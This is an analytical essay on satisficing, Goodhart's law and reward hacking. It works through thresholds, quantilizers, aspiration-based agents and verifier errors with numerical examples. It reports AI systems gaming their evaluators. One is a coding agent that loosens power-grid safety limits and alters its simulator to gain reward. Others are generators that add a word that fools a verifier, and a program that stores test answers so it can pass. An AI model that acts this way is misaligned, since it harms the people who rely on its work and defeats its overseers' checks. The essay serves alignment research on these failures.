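# Satisficing when errors in the acceptability estimate are systematic or exploitable

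## Thresholds, estimates and three kinds of error

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A satisficer estimates how good each option is and accepts one whose estimate reaches a threshold. Because estimates contain errors, some options reach the threshold even though they are worse than estimated. How much harm this does depends on what causes the errors, and above all on whether something about the option itself causes them.

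A traveller choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar town goes down the list on a review site and books the first one with an average rating of at least four stars. *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011) gives the reason for stopping there: the effort of finding out about more restaurants may well outweigh everything at stake in one dinner. The argument is less obvious for choosing a university, and may fail where lives depend on the decision.

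In a stricter case from software, a programmer needs a function that counts the days between two dates. She asks a language model for candidates, runs each one against twenty tests, and keeps the first that passes them all. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tests rarely cover every case. A function can therefore pass all twenty and still return wrong answers.

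The same terms apply to both cases. An *option* is anything a person or a machine could choose, such as a restaurant, a program, a plan or an answer. Its *true value*, written V, is how good it is by the standard that matters, here the quality of the dinner or the correctness of the function for every pair of dates. The *evaluator* gives the option a score, called the *estimate* and written U. The review site and the test suite are both evaluators. An evaluator that can only accept or reject, like the test suite, is also called a verifier. The *error* is U − V. The *generator* proposes the options, and in the software case it is the language model. The *threshold* is the estimate an option must reach to be accepted. A *false acceptance*, or false positive, is an option that passes although its true value is too low, such as a function that ignores leap years but passes because no test spans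 a 29 February.

A satisficer accepts some option whose estimate clears the threshold. A maximiser takes the option with the highest estimate, and a quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of a *base distribution*, the distribution of options before any selection.

Herbert Simon, an American economist and political scientist, developed the idea of satisficing in the 1950s. He wanted a theory of choice that people with limited information and limited powers of calculation could follow. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he imagines a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One reason Simon gives for treating offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory is that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next, so he takes the first satisfactory one. The threshold, which Simon calls the aspiration level, rises when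 the seller finds satisfactory options easily and falls when he does not. Chess players similarly look for a good move rather than the best one. Simon tried this approach on two middle-game positions and estimated that it reduced the continuations a player needed to examine from about 10²⁴ to fewer than 100.

Simon's seller knows that an offer of $16,000 is worth $16,000 and is uncertain only about future offers. People choosing restaurants or programs have to estimate what each option is worth.

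### What independent noise does

Suppose that true values follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), that errors follow another standard normal distribution, independent of the first, and that the satisficer accepts any estimate of 2 or more. The estimate U is the sum of the two, so it is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The threshold then lies √2 standard deviations above the mean, and about 7.9% of options pass. Their average estimate is

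E[U | U ≥ 2] = √2 × φ(√2) / (1 − Φ(√2)) ≈ 2.64,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. True value and error have the same distribution and enter U in the same way, so each accounts for half of the total. The average true value of an accepted option is therefore about 1.32.

Accepted options are better on average than the full set of options, whose mean true value is 0. But they are much worse than their estimates suggest, and roughly 82% of them have a true value below 2. If the chooser needs a value of at least 2, these are all false acceptances. In *The Satisficer's Curse*, Marks (2013) names this effect and defines it as a systematic overvaluation that occurs whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. Marks regards it as the most general of a family of effects that includes the winner's curse in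 auctions and the optimizer's curse, which affects maximisers.

This can happen even when the estimates are unbiased. An option with a true value of 1 passes only if its error is at least 1. An option with a true value of 3 can pass with an error as low as −1, but only about one option in 740 is that good. Most options that pass therefore have positive errors, even though errors across all options are as often negative as positive.

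An error is dangerous when it depends on features of the options before selection: among all the options that the generator might propose, those with some feature have different errors from other options of the same true value. Calling the error "correlated with the selection criterion" is too loose, because even noise that has nothing to do with the options is correlated with the estimate that contains it. In the example, that correlation is 0.71. A correlation between true value and error among the accepted options does not identify a dangerous case either, because selection itself creates one. In the example it is about −0.73, because an option with a low true value needed a large error to be accepted and an option with a high true value did not.

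A satisficer who knows the distributions can correct for independent noise. In the example, the best guess at V for an option with estimate u is u/2. A chooser who wants accepted options to have an average true value of 2 can raise the threshold to about 3.54, which lengthens the average search from 13 options to about 164. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider this sort of noise the easiest form of the problem to overcome, using Bayesian estimation. But they add that the calculation is often intractable and that one should trust it only if the prior reflects the world well enough.

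Assuming normally distributed noise is also optimistic. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a mathematical forum post, keeps the error independent of the true value but changes the shape of the distributions. If very large errors are much more common than very large true values (the error has a heavier tail), the average true value of accepted options first rises with the threshold, then falls back to the average for all options. *Catastrophic Goodhart* extends the result to language models trained on human feedback. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the model that training started from.

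Unbiased errors can also do damage if their spread differs from option to option. A comment under the forum post gives an example in which errors have a standard deviation of 2 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. The best options therefore have perfect estimates. But at high thresholds, nearly every option that passes has a true value between −1 and 1, because an error of 6 in that range is far more common than a true value of 6. The problem can also arise at moderate thresholds. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online encyclopedia article on AI alignment, describes five actions worth $10 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $2, and five that lose $20 each, with estimates that have a standard deviation of $100. A satisficer who accepts any estimate of $12 or more will pass each good action with a probability of 16% and each bad one with a probability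 of 37%.

### Errors that follow features of the options

Random error is easiest to define precisely for a verifier, which supplies the reward signal when developers train language models on questions with checkable answers, such as the sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Egashira and colleagues call a verifier's error *random* if, given the correct verdict, it is independent of the question and the model's output. For example, a verifier makes random errors if it passes every wrong answer with a probability of 20%, whatever the answer contains. Its error rates for right and wrong answers may differ, but it cannot be more likely to pass one wrong answer than another. The errors in the two examples above also count as random by this definition, even though their spreads are unequal, because the spreads depend only on true value.

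*Systematic* error depends on the question and the output, so it recurs wherever the relevant feature does. Suppose a verifier passes any answer, right or wrong, whose length is within a narrow range. Length then affects the chance of acceptance, even though it has nothing to do with arithmetic. The error is still systematic if the feature only makes false acceptance more likely, for example by raising its chance from 5% to 80%.

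An *exploitable* error is a systematic false acceptance whose cause the generator can produce through learning or search. For example, a verifier might pass every output containing the word "Certainly", which is easy to add. A verifier that wrongly passes outputs because they fall within a narrow range of lengths is harder to exploit, and in most of Egashira and colleagues' training runs with such a verifier, the models made little use of the error.

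Exploitability therefore depends on the generator as well as the evaluator. On the review site, one critic's bad mood is close to random error. Diners who rate the view raise the score of every restaurant on the harbour. That error is systematic, but the owner of a restaurant by the railway cannot do much to exploit it. He can, however, offer a free dessert for every five-star review. The equivalent for the date function is a program that stores the twenty expected answers and looks them up. An honest programmer would not write it, but a search that selects only for passing would not rule it out.

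Simon (1953), an early draft of his paper, had already described a similar problem in chess. An attacking player may count as clearly won some positions that the opponent could defend. The attacker is then satisficing with a faulty evaluator, and the defender tries to find the lines that the attacker has analysed badly.

An average error rate does not distinguish these cases. Suppose one generated answer in five is correct, and compare two verifiers that accept every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. The first accepts wrong answers at random, while the second accepts those that contain a particular word, which appears in 5% of them. The two perform alike on answers straight from the base distribution. Each passes 20 correct and 4 wrong answers out of every hundred, so a satisficer who takes the first answer to pass has a one-in-six chance of taking a wrong one.

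Now suppose the generator conducts a *directed search*, meaning that it uses the verifier's output to decide what to propose next. It proposes more answers like those that passed. With the verifier that errs by chance, only correctness makes an answer more likely to pass, but with the other verifier, the generator can also copy the word that gets answers accepted. Once every answer contains that word, every answer passes, and if the generator has become no better at arithmetic, the satisficer has a four in five chance of accepting a false answer. The verifier is the same as before, but its 5% error rate applied to the original distribution of answers, and the search has changed that distribution. A lower initial error rate does not guarantee a better result. Egashira and colleagues report a case in which the verifier that started with fewer false acceptances led to the worse training outcome.

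### The four Goodhart variants

AI alignment researchers usually discuss these problems under the name Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law is, roughly, that a measure becomes a worse guide once people use it as a target. Arbital gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code and so made lines of code an even poorer indicator of productivity. A *Goodhart failure* is a loss of true value caused by selecting on an imperfect estimate of it.

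Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In their basic model, a regulator satisfices by setting a threshold c and permitting every system state that scores at least c.

- Regressional Goodhart is the normal-noise example. Selecting for a high score also selects for a lucky error, and no inexact measure escapes this.
- Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the score no longer tracks the goal as it did in the region where people first observed it. Instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits are an example, and the error is systematic.
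- Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes and the intervention breaks the link between score and goal, as when a person carries an umbrella in order to make it rain (the example is from Demski and Garrabrant). The error is again systematic, but the chooser's own action brings it about.
- Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. In colonial India, the story goes, people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones, which is exploitable error in its plainest form.

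The correspondence is inexact because an exploitable error does not require an adversary. An ordinary search can find the word that makes the verifier accept without anyone intending to deceive it, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that a rich enough space of options is bound to contain some that act as adversaries would. They also suggest that as optimisation grows stronger, the variants tend to appear in order, first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial.

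If that sequence is right, it gives some reason to prefer a satisficer to a maximiser, because an agent that stops at a good enough option may stop before the worse failures begin. But an option can also clear the threshold only because the evaluator made an error, and the satisficer's rule cannot distinguish that option from a good one. It is therefore unclear whether accepting "good enough" still limits the harm when the error is not random.

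## The view that stopping at good enough limits the damage

Supporters of a threshold claim that Goodhart failures grow with selection pressure, which a threshold limits. Someone who selects mildly on a flawed estimate gets options much like those on which the estimate proved useful. As they select harder, they get more unusual options, where large errors are more common.

One way to measure the pressure is to count how many times a rule halves the set of options. In the earlier example with normal noise, 7.9% of options reached the threshold of 2, which amounts to log₂(1/0.079) ≈ 3.7 halvings, or 3.7 bits. If the options are drawn independently from the same base distribution, the satisficer applies 3.7 bits however many options the generator can supply, because it takes the first one that passes. A maximiser that examines a million options applies about 20 bits, and it applies more if a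 faster computer lets it examine more options.

*Principled Satisficing To Avoid Goodhart*, an essay from 2024, makes the case informally with an example about food. People like sweet things because sugar once meant scarce energy. Someone who knows this might wrongly conclude that the body needs only fuel, ignore all cravings, and live on olive oil and vitamin pills, a diet that could kill them. The essay recommends keeping plenty of fruit in the house and eating it in ordinary ways, using pleasure to measure whether something is good for you without trying to increase it for its own sake. This gives up some pleasure, but it stays close to habits that already meet many needs nobody can list. The essay also suggests that anyone who does experiment should predict which cravings will conflict with the change, and stop if the prediction is wrong.

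The essay contains no mathematics and claims only that satisficing helps finite agents. It concedes that its advice does not define a safe goal for an agent with unlimited computing power. Even for finite agents, much of the protection in the example comes from familiar options and from a second signal, the cravings, that can overrule the theory, and a bare threshold includes neither.

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen proposes a way to decide how much optimization pressure is safe. The agent starts from a base distribution of policies (rules for choosing actions), such as a model of how people behave. Developers test the value estimate on cases from that distribution that they held back from training, to obtain an upper limit on its average error in ordinary situations. The agent then considers every value function consistent with that limit, including those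 that make the estimate as wrong as possible about the policies the agent favors. It picks the distribution over policies whose worst-case value across these functions is highest.

If the limit applies to the average distance between the estimate and the true value, the best distribution is always a quantilizer. Gillen credits this result to Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers. With Gillen's own kind of limit, the best distribution sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring policies because their estimates are too noisy. The result carries over to thresholds, because a satisficer who draws from the base distribution until an option passes is as likely to end up with any given option as a quantilizer that draws from all the options above the threshold. A more reliable estimate therefore justifies a higher threshold.

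This approach may be too cautious. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the theoretical upper limit on the error is about 16%, while the actual error is about 1.8%. An agent that relied on this limit would have to assume about nine times the real error. Gillen admits that the method allows strong optimisation only when the value estimate is very reliable, and that developers would be tempted to bypass it. Tests on ordinary cases also reveal little about situations that never occur in the base distribution.

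### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

A rule that accepts every option with an estimated value of at least t also accepts the option with the highest estimate, so a satisficer may still behave like a maximiser. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tries to prevent this by giving its agents a target to hit, which the project calls an aspiration.

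The project's introduction, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, explains the method with a robot butler that shops for apples. The butler can stay at home, walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which arrives before closing time in two cases out of three. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples. The number of apples is the only metric, and the household wants 2.5 on average.

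1. The agent works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected number of apples that each action still allows. The range is 3 to 6 for walking, 2 to 4 for public transport, and 0 for staying at home.
2. It gives each action its own target, which is the overall target if that lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range. Walking gets 3, public transport 2.5 and staying at home 0.
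3. It picks one action whose target is at or below 2.5 and one whose target is at or above 2.5. Any such pair will do.
4. It chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average come out at 2.5. If the pair is staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6.
5. It acts, observes the result and rescales the target. Suppose it took public transport. Its target of 2.5 was a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if it reaches the market, the new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If it arrives too late, the new target is 0. The average is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

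The agent repeats steps 2 to 5 until the task ends. If its model of the world is correct and the initial target is feasible, it achieves the target exactly in expectation, because steps 4 and 5 both preserve the average.

An agent can hit its target and still be unsafe. In the introduction's example, an agent that must return the global mean temperature to its pre-industrial level could do so on average by tossing a weighted coin between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The benefit has to come from the free choice in step 3. Usually only one policy, or a few equivalent ones, will maximise a quantity, but many will achieve a middling value, and even more will fall within a target range. The designer can use this freedom to favour safer policies. In a discussion under *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, another post in the series, the project endorses a reader's summary that the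 policies to be mixed should come from some "mostly safe" distribution. The policies that come closest to the target might themselves result from intense optimisation for exactly that number.

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the algorithm to several metrics at once and suggest criteria for the free choice. The agent might stay close to a default policy learned from watching people. It might also avoid states from which it could throw its surroundings into disorder if it malfunctioned, measured by the greatest unpredictability (entropy) that any policy could cause from there. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising safety by these criteria, because optimisation causes the trouble. They prefer a random choice weighted towards the safer actions. An ordinary satisficer is the special case in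 which the target range extends up to the highest achievable value. Even an agent that starts this way can acquire a real upper limit later, because the algorithm shrinks the range as it goes.

These guarantees all concern the metric, which corresponds to the estimate U. If the butler's camera counts wax apples as fruit, the algorithm will meet its target with wax apples as readily as with real ones. An upper limit removes the incentive to look for the largest possible miscount, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer a correct count. Only the default policy might keep the butler from going to a candle shop, because people who want apples do not go there. As with the cravings, the protection comes from information outside the estimate.

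### How true value changes as the threshold rises

These proposals assume that mild selection does some good before strong selection does harm. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* shows when this holds for errors that are independent of true value. If V is the true value and X is the error, the estimate is U = V + X. A satisficer who samples from the base distribution with threshold t gets an average true value of E[V | V + X ≥ t]. The paper's theorem describes how this average changes as t grows.

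- Suppose X is subexponential (roughly, extreme errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution) and the tail of X is heavier than that of V by more than a linear factor. Then E[V | V + X ≥ t] returns to E[V], the average over all options.
- Suppose instead that the right tail of X is lighter than an exponential, as it is for normal or bounded errors. Then, if V has no upper limit, E[V | V + X ≥ t] grows without limit.

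The reason is how the value V and the error X are most likely to combine to reach a high total. If both are standard normal, the probability density at (v, x) is proportional to exp(−(v² + x²)/2). A total of t is most likely to come from an even split, which minimises v² + x², so V and X rise together as t rises. If both densities are instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), the quantity to minimise for nonnegative v and x is √v + √x, and an even split maximises it. For a total of 100, an even split gives √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1, while getting the whole total from one component gives 10. The score of an option that passes will then come almost entirely from its value or almost entirely from its error. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, it will nearly always come from the error, and such options have ordinary true values.

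Independence between error and true value also ensures that, at every threshold t, the accepted options are on average at least as good as a random draw. An option with true value v passes if its error is at least t − v, so a higher v lowers the error it needs. This guarantee offers little reassurance if a random draw is likely to be bad.

A theorem about the limit does not settle what happens at the moderate thresholds that satisficers use. Suppose V is standard normal and one estimate in 1,000, chosen at random, is 10 too high, while the rest are exact. With a threshold of 1, accepted options have an average true value of 1.52. The average peaks at about 2.4, for a threshold of about 2.4, then drops to 1.89 at a threshold of 3 and 0.13 at a threshold of 4, where 97% of the options that pass do so by mistake. Because these errors are bounded, this is the theorem's favourable case, and the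 average true value eventually recovers. It is 4.2 at a threshold of 14, but only about one option in 32 million passes.

The example supports stopping early, provided one knows where the peak is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculate when selection becomes counterproductive for several distributions. They write ε for the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. If true values are uniform between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law (a heavy-tailed distribution), then once the accepted fraction falls to roughly ε, higher estimates among the accepted options tend to go with lower true values. A correlation of 0.99 between estimate and true value therefore justifies accepting the top 14% but no smaller fraction. Accepting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

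Other distributions allow much stricter selection before the reversal begins. With ε = 1/256, the same rule would put the limit at about one option in 256. But in a case where true values also follow a power law, with a thinner tail than the errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the reversal begins only at about one option in four million. What counts as a "moderate" threshold can therefore differ greatly between two estimates with the same ratio of noise to signal.

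### Tight constraints on a poor proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defends limited optimisation without assuming independent errors. It considers an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a proxy reward for what its designer wants. In one example, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator, which increases its reward but also the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

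Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. An agent that knows nothing about its environment is harmless, because even getting a change to the grid's software accepted takes competence. The status quo is the value of the best policy anyone could choose without knowing anything about the environment.

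Marklund and colleagues then constrain the agent. It chooses the distribution P over policies that maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ is the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies, the KL term measures how far P departs from P₀, and λ sets the optimisation pressure. Their "Goldilocks' Law" states that, however little information the proxy may contain, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero produce a better result on average than the status quo. The only further condition, with finitely many policies and outcomes, is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

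At λ = 0, the agent follows P₀ and obtains the status quo. For small λ, true value changes by approximately λ times the covariance between proxy reward and true reward across the policies in P₀. A little pressure therefore brings a gain at first if the proxy is even weakly positively correlated with true reward, and the proxy's worst errors begin to matter only as λ grows.

The law offers some support for using thresholds, but it is limited. It establishes that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but not that any given poor proxy is suitable, and it gives the designer no way to find λ. It also relies on a KL term, which penalises the agent for policies that are rare under P₀, whereas a threshold only rejects low scores. An agent that only has to clear a threshold could therefore choose a policy that is almost impossible under P₀.

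### What survives without independence

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* acknowledges that independence is a strong assumption and expects it to fail in practice, partly because complicated plans have larger effects on the world and are also harder to evaluate. A review published under the post gives an example. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifeless copies of smiling faces than people. The errors of an evaluator that counts smiles therefore depend on the kind of world being evaluated, unlike random noise.

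Another commenter asked why one would expect independence at all. A co-author of the post replied that it is reasonable as a toy model, though probably violated in real life. Some features of a plan make it better, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, only raise its rating. The largest errors would come from features like a trick that gets the rater to type in a very large number, and such features probably have little effect on the plan's quality. That is plausible for tricks of presentation, but it does not fit the energy grid, where the same change raises the score and makes a blackout more likely.

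El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when errors are not independent of true value, the average true value of the selected options can fall without limit as selection tightens. This can happen if worse options have heavier-tailed errors, even if errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value.

A small change to the earlier example shows the effect at ordinary thresholds. Suppose 999 options in 1,000 have exact estimates and standard normal true values as before, but the remaining one has a true value of −5 and an estimate of +5. A threshold of 2 still works well, with accepted options having an average true value of 2.06. At a threshold of 3 the average is −0.24, and at 4 it is −4.72, far worse than a random draw. The correlation between estimate and true value across all options is 0.95, so a designer who checked only the correlation would miss the problem.

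Part of the argument does survive. The covariance between estimate and true value can be split up by threshold:

Cov(U, V) = ∫ Cov(1[U ≥ t], V) dt,

where 1[U ≥ t] equals 1 if an option passes threshold t and 0 if it does not. If the left side is positive, at least one threshold must contribute a positive amount, and at that threshold the accepted options are better on average than the full set. So whenever estimate and true value are positively correlated over the base distribution, some threshold beats a random draw, however the errors depend on the options. This is the counterpart for thresholds of the Goldilocks result, and it has the same weakness, because it does not reveal which threshold to use. To find out, the designer needs the true values of a sample of options that pass, and the sample must be large enough to include the rare bad ones.

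Neither the cap on selection pressure nor the quantilizer bound, which turns that cap into a limit on expected harm, requires independence. Aspiration-based designs also keep their freedom to choose among policies, since this requires only that many policies meet the target. But that freedom helps only if the safety criteria catch options that the estimate gets wrong.

All these surviving arguments except the one about aspirations assume a fixed base distribution. In the last example, a threshold of 2 was safe because only one option in 1,000 was bad but had a high estimate. If the generator learns to propose such options until they make up 10% of the total, the same threshold gives an average true value of about −3.7.

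## The view that a threshold gives no protection against a search aimed at the evaluator

Critics of thresholds start from the possibility that the generator changes what it proposes. A threshold sets how high the estimate must be but doesn't restrict how an option gets it. For example, a program that looks up twenty stored answers meets the same threshold as one that calculates them.

Arbital gives the example of a regulator that requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3%, defined in some particular way. Accountants then adjust the balance sheets until they show as much capital as the definition allows, and the figure becomes a much poorer indicator of a bank's stability. A bank that only wanted to reach 3% could use the same methods and stop sooner.

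Marklund and colleagues call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes, so that an outcome earns the same reward however the agent produced it. They contrast this with objectives that evaluate actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because they ignore means, which lets a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A threshold on such an objective still ignores means, so it keeps both this benefit and the risk that comes with it.

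### Selection finds errors that nobody is looking for

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. As with the satisficer's curse, selecting for high values of U favours options whose estimates are too high, even if the agent isn't trying to find errors.

According to Arbital, the same thing happens even when the agent never compares a list of options. Gradient ascent, for example, changes a policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises the estimate fastest. If an error makes the estimate rise in some direction, the process follows the error. A threshold stops the process earlier, but every step before then follows the same gradient.

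Suppose a written plan's score is a + 3b, where a is the quality of the plan and b is the polish of its presentation, which is worth nothing. Starting from zero, gradient ascent adds three units of polish for every unit of quality. When the score reaches 10, quality has contributed 1 and polish 9, and the proportions are the same at any other score. If polish also did harm, a lower threshold would reduce the harm, because the search would stop sooner. The claim that a threshold gives no protection is therefore too strong for errors that build up gradually, though it is more plausible for exploits that work completely or not at all.

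The online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* applies the argument to planning. Its opening post asks where any pressure against an AI system's safety would come from if nobody is attacking the system. One answer is that the pressure comes from the system's own planner, and it describes an agent made of three neural networks:

- A value network estimates how good a state of the world is.
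- A world model predicts what each action would lead to.
- An action network suggests actions that are likely to be good.

The agent uses the three together in a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and spends more effort on those that have scored well so far. The agent then takes the action whose predicted outcome has the highest value. If the value network mistakenly gives some strange plan a very high value, the search is likely to head towards that plan. The planner is therefore an adversary from the designer's point of view, even though it is working as designed.

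The agent in this answer is a maximiser. A designer could turn it into a satisficer by stopping the search at the first plan that the value network scores above a threshold. But the search would still use the network's scores to choose which branches to explore, so it would still move towards plans that the network overrates. The change would help only if the search found a good plan before an overrated one.

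### An illustration with two ways to pass

The following example uses invented numbers to show what the outcome depends on. Each proposal is an honest pass with probability h, an exploit that passes with probability x, and otherwise a failure. The satisficer accepts the first proposal that passes. The probability that it rejects k proposals and then accepts an exploit is (1 − h − x)ᵏ × x. Adding this up over all values of k gives

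share of false acceptances = x / (h + x).

Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is an exploit. One proposal in ten can pass a low threshold without exploiting the evaluator, but only one in 1,000 can pass a high threshold that way. Suppose also that a directed search can raise the share of exploits to one in ten.

| | Undirected proposals (x = 0.001) | Directed search (x = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (h = 0.10) | 1% false | 50% false |
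| High threshold (h = 0.001) | 50% false | 99% false |

Raising the threshold here increases the share of passes that are false, because it makes honest passes a hundred times rarer and leaves exploits as common as before. A program that has stored the expected answers passes twenty tests out of twenty as easily as fifteen. In general, a higher threshold increases the false share whenever it reduces the rate of honest passes (h) by a larger factor than the rate of exploits (x). With normally distributed noise, a higher threshold reduces the false share, because large errors in an option's favor become rare faster than good options do.

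The problem does not show up in the overall pass rate. With a low threshold and undirected proposals, 10.1% of proposals pass, and 1% of those accepted are false. With a high threshold and directed search, 10.1% still pass, but 99% of those accepted are false. Someone who raised the threshold and then saw the pass rate recover might conclude that the generator had improved.

Directed search raises x faster than h only if exploits are easier to reproduce than honest successes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking as a systematic shift of probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy and do worse on the true objective. Suppose the generator proposes variations on whatever passed in the last round. A word that fools the verifier works whatever else the answer contains, so 90% of the variations on an exploit might pass. Small changes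 to a correct calculation usually spoil it, so perhaps only 30% of the variations on an honest answer pass. The ratio of exploits to honest passes then triples each round. With the low threshold it starts at 1 to 100, and after five rounds 71% of the passing options are exploits. If honest work were easier to vary, the same procedure would eliminate the exploits over time.

In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a language model can give three answers to a prompt. The paper uses the example to show how maximisation selects a rare "hack", but the same figures also imply that there may be little room for a safe threshold.

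| Answer | Frequency | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

With no threshold, the average acceptability is 0.74. A threshold of 0.60 removes the mediocre answer and raises the average to 0.88, though about 4% of the accepted answers are hacks. A threshold of 0.63 leaves only the hack, and the average drops to 0.40. If the model learned to propose the hack half of the time and split the rest equally between the other answers, the average with a threshold of 0.60 would be 0.57, which is worse than accepting everything the original model proposed.

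A designer who knew these figures would choose 0.60. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that designers of general-purpose AI cannot know the equivalent figures, because the gap between the proxy and the goal can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves out. It concludes that optimisation must be limited, because nobody can tell in advance where the proxy will break down. But designers who cannot tell this will also find it hard to decide where to set the limit.

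A satisficer is also vulnerable to some errors that would not mislead a maximiser. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies mistakes in reward models by their effect on training. Maximising the proxy can lead to reward hacking if a bad output receives a higher proxy reward than the best output. To mislead a satisficer, the bad output only has to reach the threshold. If the best output scores 0.9, the bad one scores 0.8 and all others score below 0.7, a maximiser takes the best output, while a satisficer with a threshold of 0.7 may take either of the top two.

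The paper also shows that a bad output can interfere with training when its reward is mediocre, meaning above the initial model's average but below the reward for the best output. The model can stall near the bad output for some time before it improves further. If developers stopped training as soon as the reward reached a modest threshold, they might stop during the stall.

### Which of the passing options the agent takes

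When several options pass, the threshold does not determine which one the agent takes, so the choice depends on something else, such as the order of the search, a habit, or the resources each option requires. Stuart Armstrong named this problem in the title of a 2015 forum post, *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*.

Effort is a natural tie-breaker, since saving effort is one of the main reasons to satisfice. But an agent that takes the passing option requiring the least effort will prefer an exploit whenever it takes less effort than honest work. Suppose that honest work with a score of t takes t² hours and that an exploit takes four hours and passes at any threshold. At a threshold of 1, honest work takes one hour, so the agent does it. At a threshold of 3, honest work would take nine hours, so the agent uses the exploit. The two take equally long at a threshold of 2, so in this example a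 lower threshold protects against the exploit by making honest work the faster way to pass.

The threshold can also leave the agent free to neglect things that the estimate omits. In his forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy tracks only some of the features that matter. In one of his examples, the true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. If the agent starts at x = y = 3, where the true value is 6, and maximises the proxy, it ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where the true value is about 4.25.

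A satisficer that requires x to be at least 3.2 could choose x = 3.2 and y ≈ 3.43, for a true value of 6.63, close to the best possible. But if it also saves resources, it will choose x = 3.2 and y = 0, which uses about half of the budget and yields a true value of 3.2, lower than the maximiser's result. Both agents remove beauty, the maximiser because it needs the resources for happiness and the resource-saving satisficer because beauty uses resources without raising the estimate.

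The theorem Neth discusses states that if the optimisation converges on the proxy's maximum, all features missing from the proxy end at their lowest values. It does not apply to a satisficer that stops short of the maximum, but such a satisficer still has an incentive to economise. Neth considers stopping once the true value begins to fall, but this assumes that someone can tell when it is falling, which is difficult when some of what matters is hard to measure or the effects are delayed.

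### A proxy that is accurate almost everywhere

Careful testing can fail to remove the errors that a search could exploit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that a proxy can pass a very demanding test and still lead to the worst possible result when an agent optimises it.

In their main model, each state of the world is a point in a cube with any number of dimensions. Human value f and the agent's value function g are both continuous and range from 0 to 1. Researchers sample states from some probability density and approve g if the probability that it differs from f by more than α is below β. The theorem states that for every f, and however small α and β are, some catastrophic g passes this test. A g is catastrophic if the expected human value falls to its minimum as the agent's optimising power increases without limit. This must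 hold for every initial distribution that gives all states some weight, and for every optimiser that concentrates probability on the states with the highest g.

The proof constructs such a function.

1. Start with f and trim its extremes, so that nothing scores below λ or above 1 − λ. If λ is at most α/2, the test tolerates the change.
2. Choose a state b that is as bad as possible for people, so that f(b) = 0. Add a narrow spike around b in which g rises to 1. (Another spike lowers g to 0 elsewhere, which the definition of a value function requires.)
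3. Make the spikes so narrow that a sampled state falls inside them with a probability below β. The function now passes the test.
4. Since b is the only state with g = 1, increasing optimisation eventually moves all the probability to states near b.

Only step 4 needs full maximisation. It relies on the lemma that if all the scores in a set of states stay below some fixed number less than 1, the probability of that set goes to zero as optimising power grows. A satisficer does not concentrate probability in this way, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

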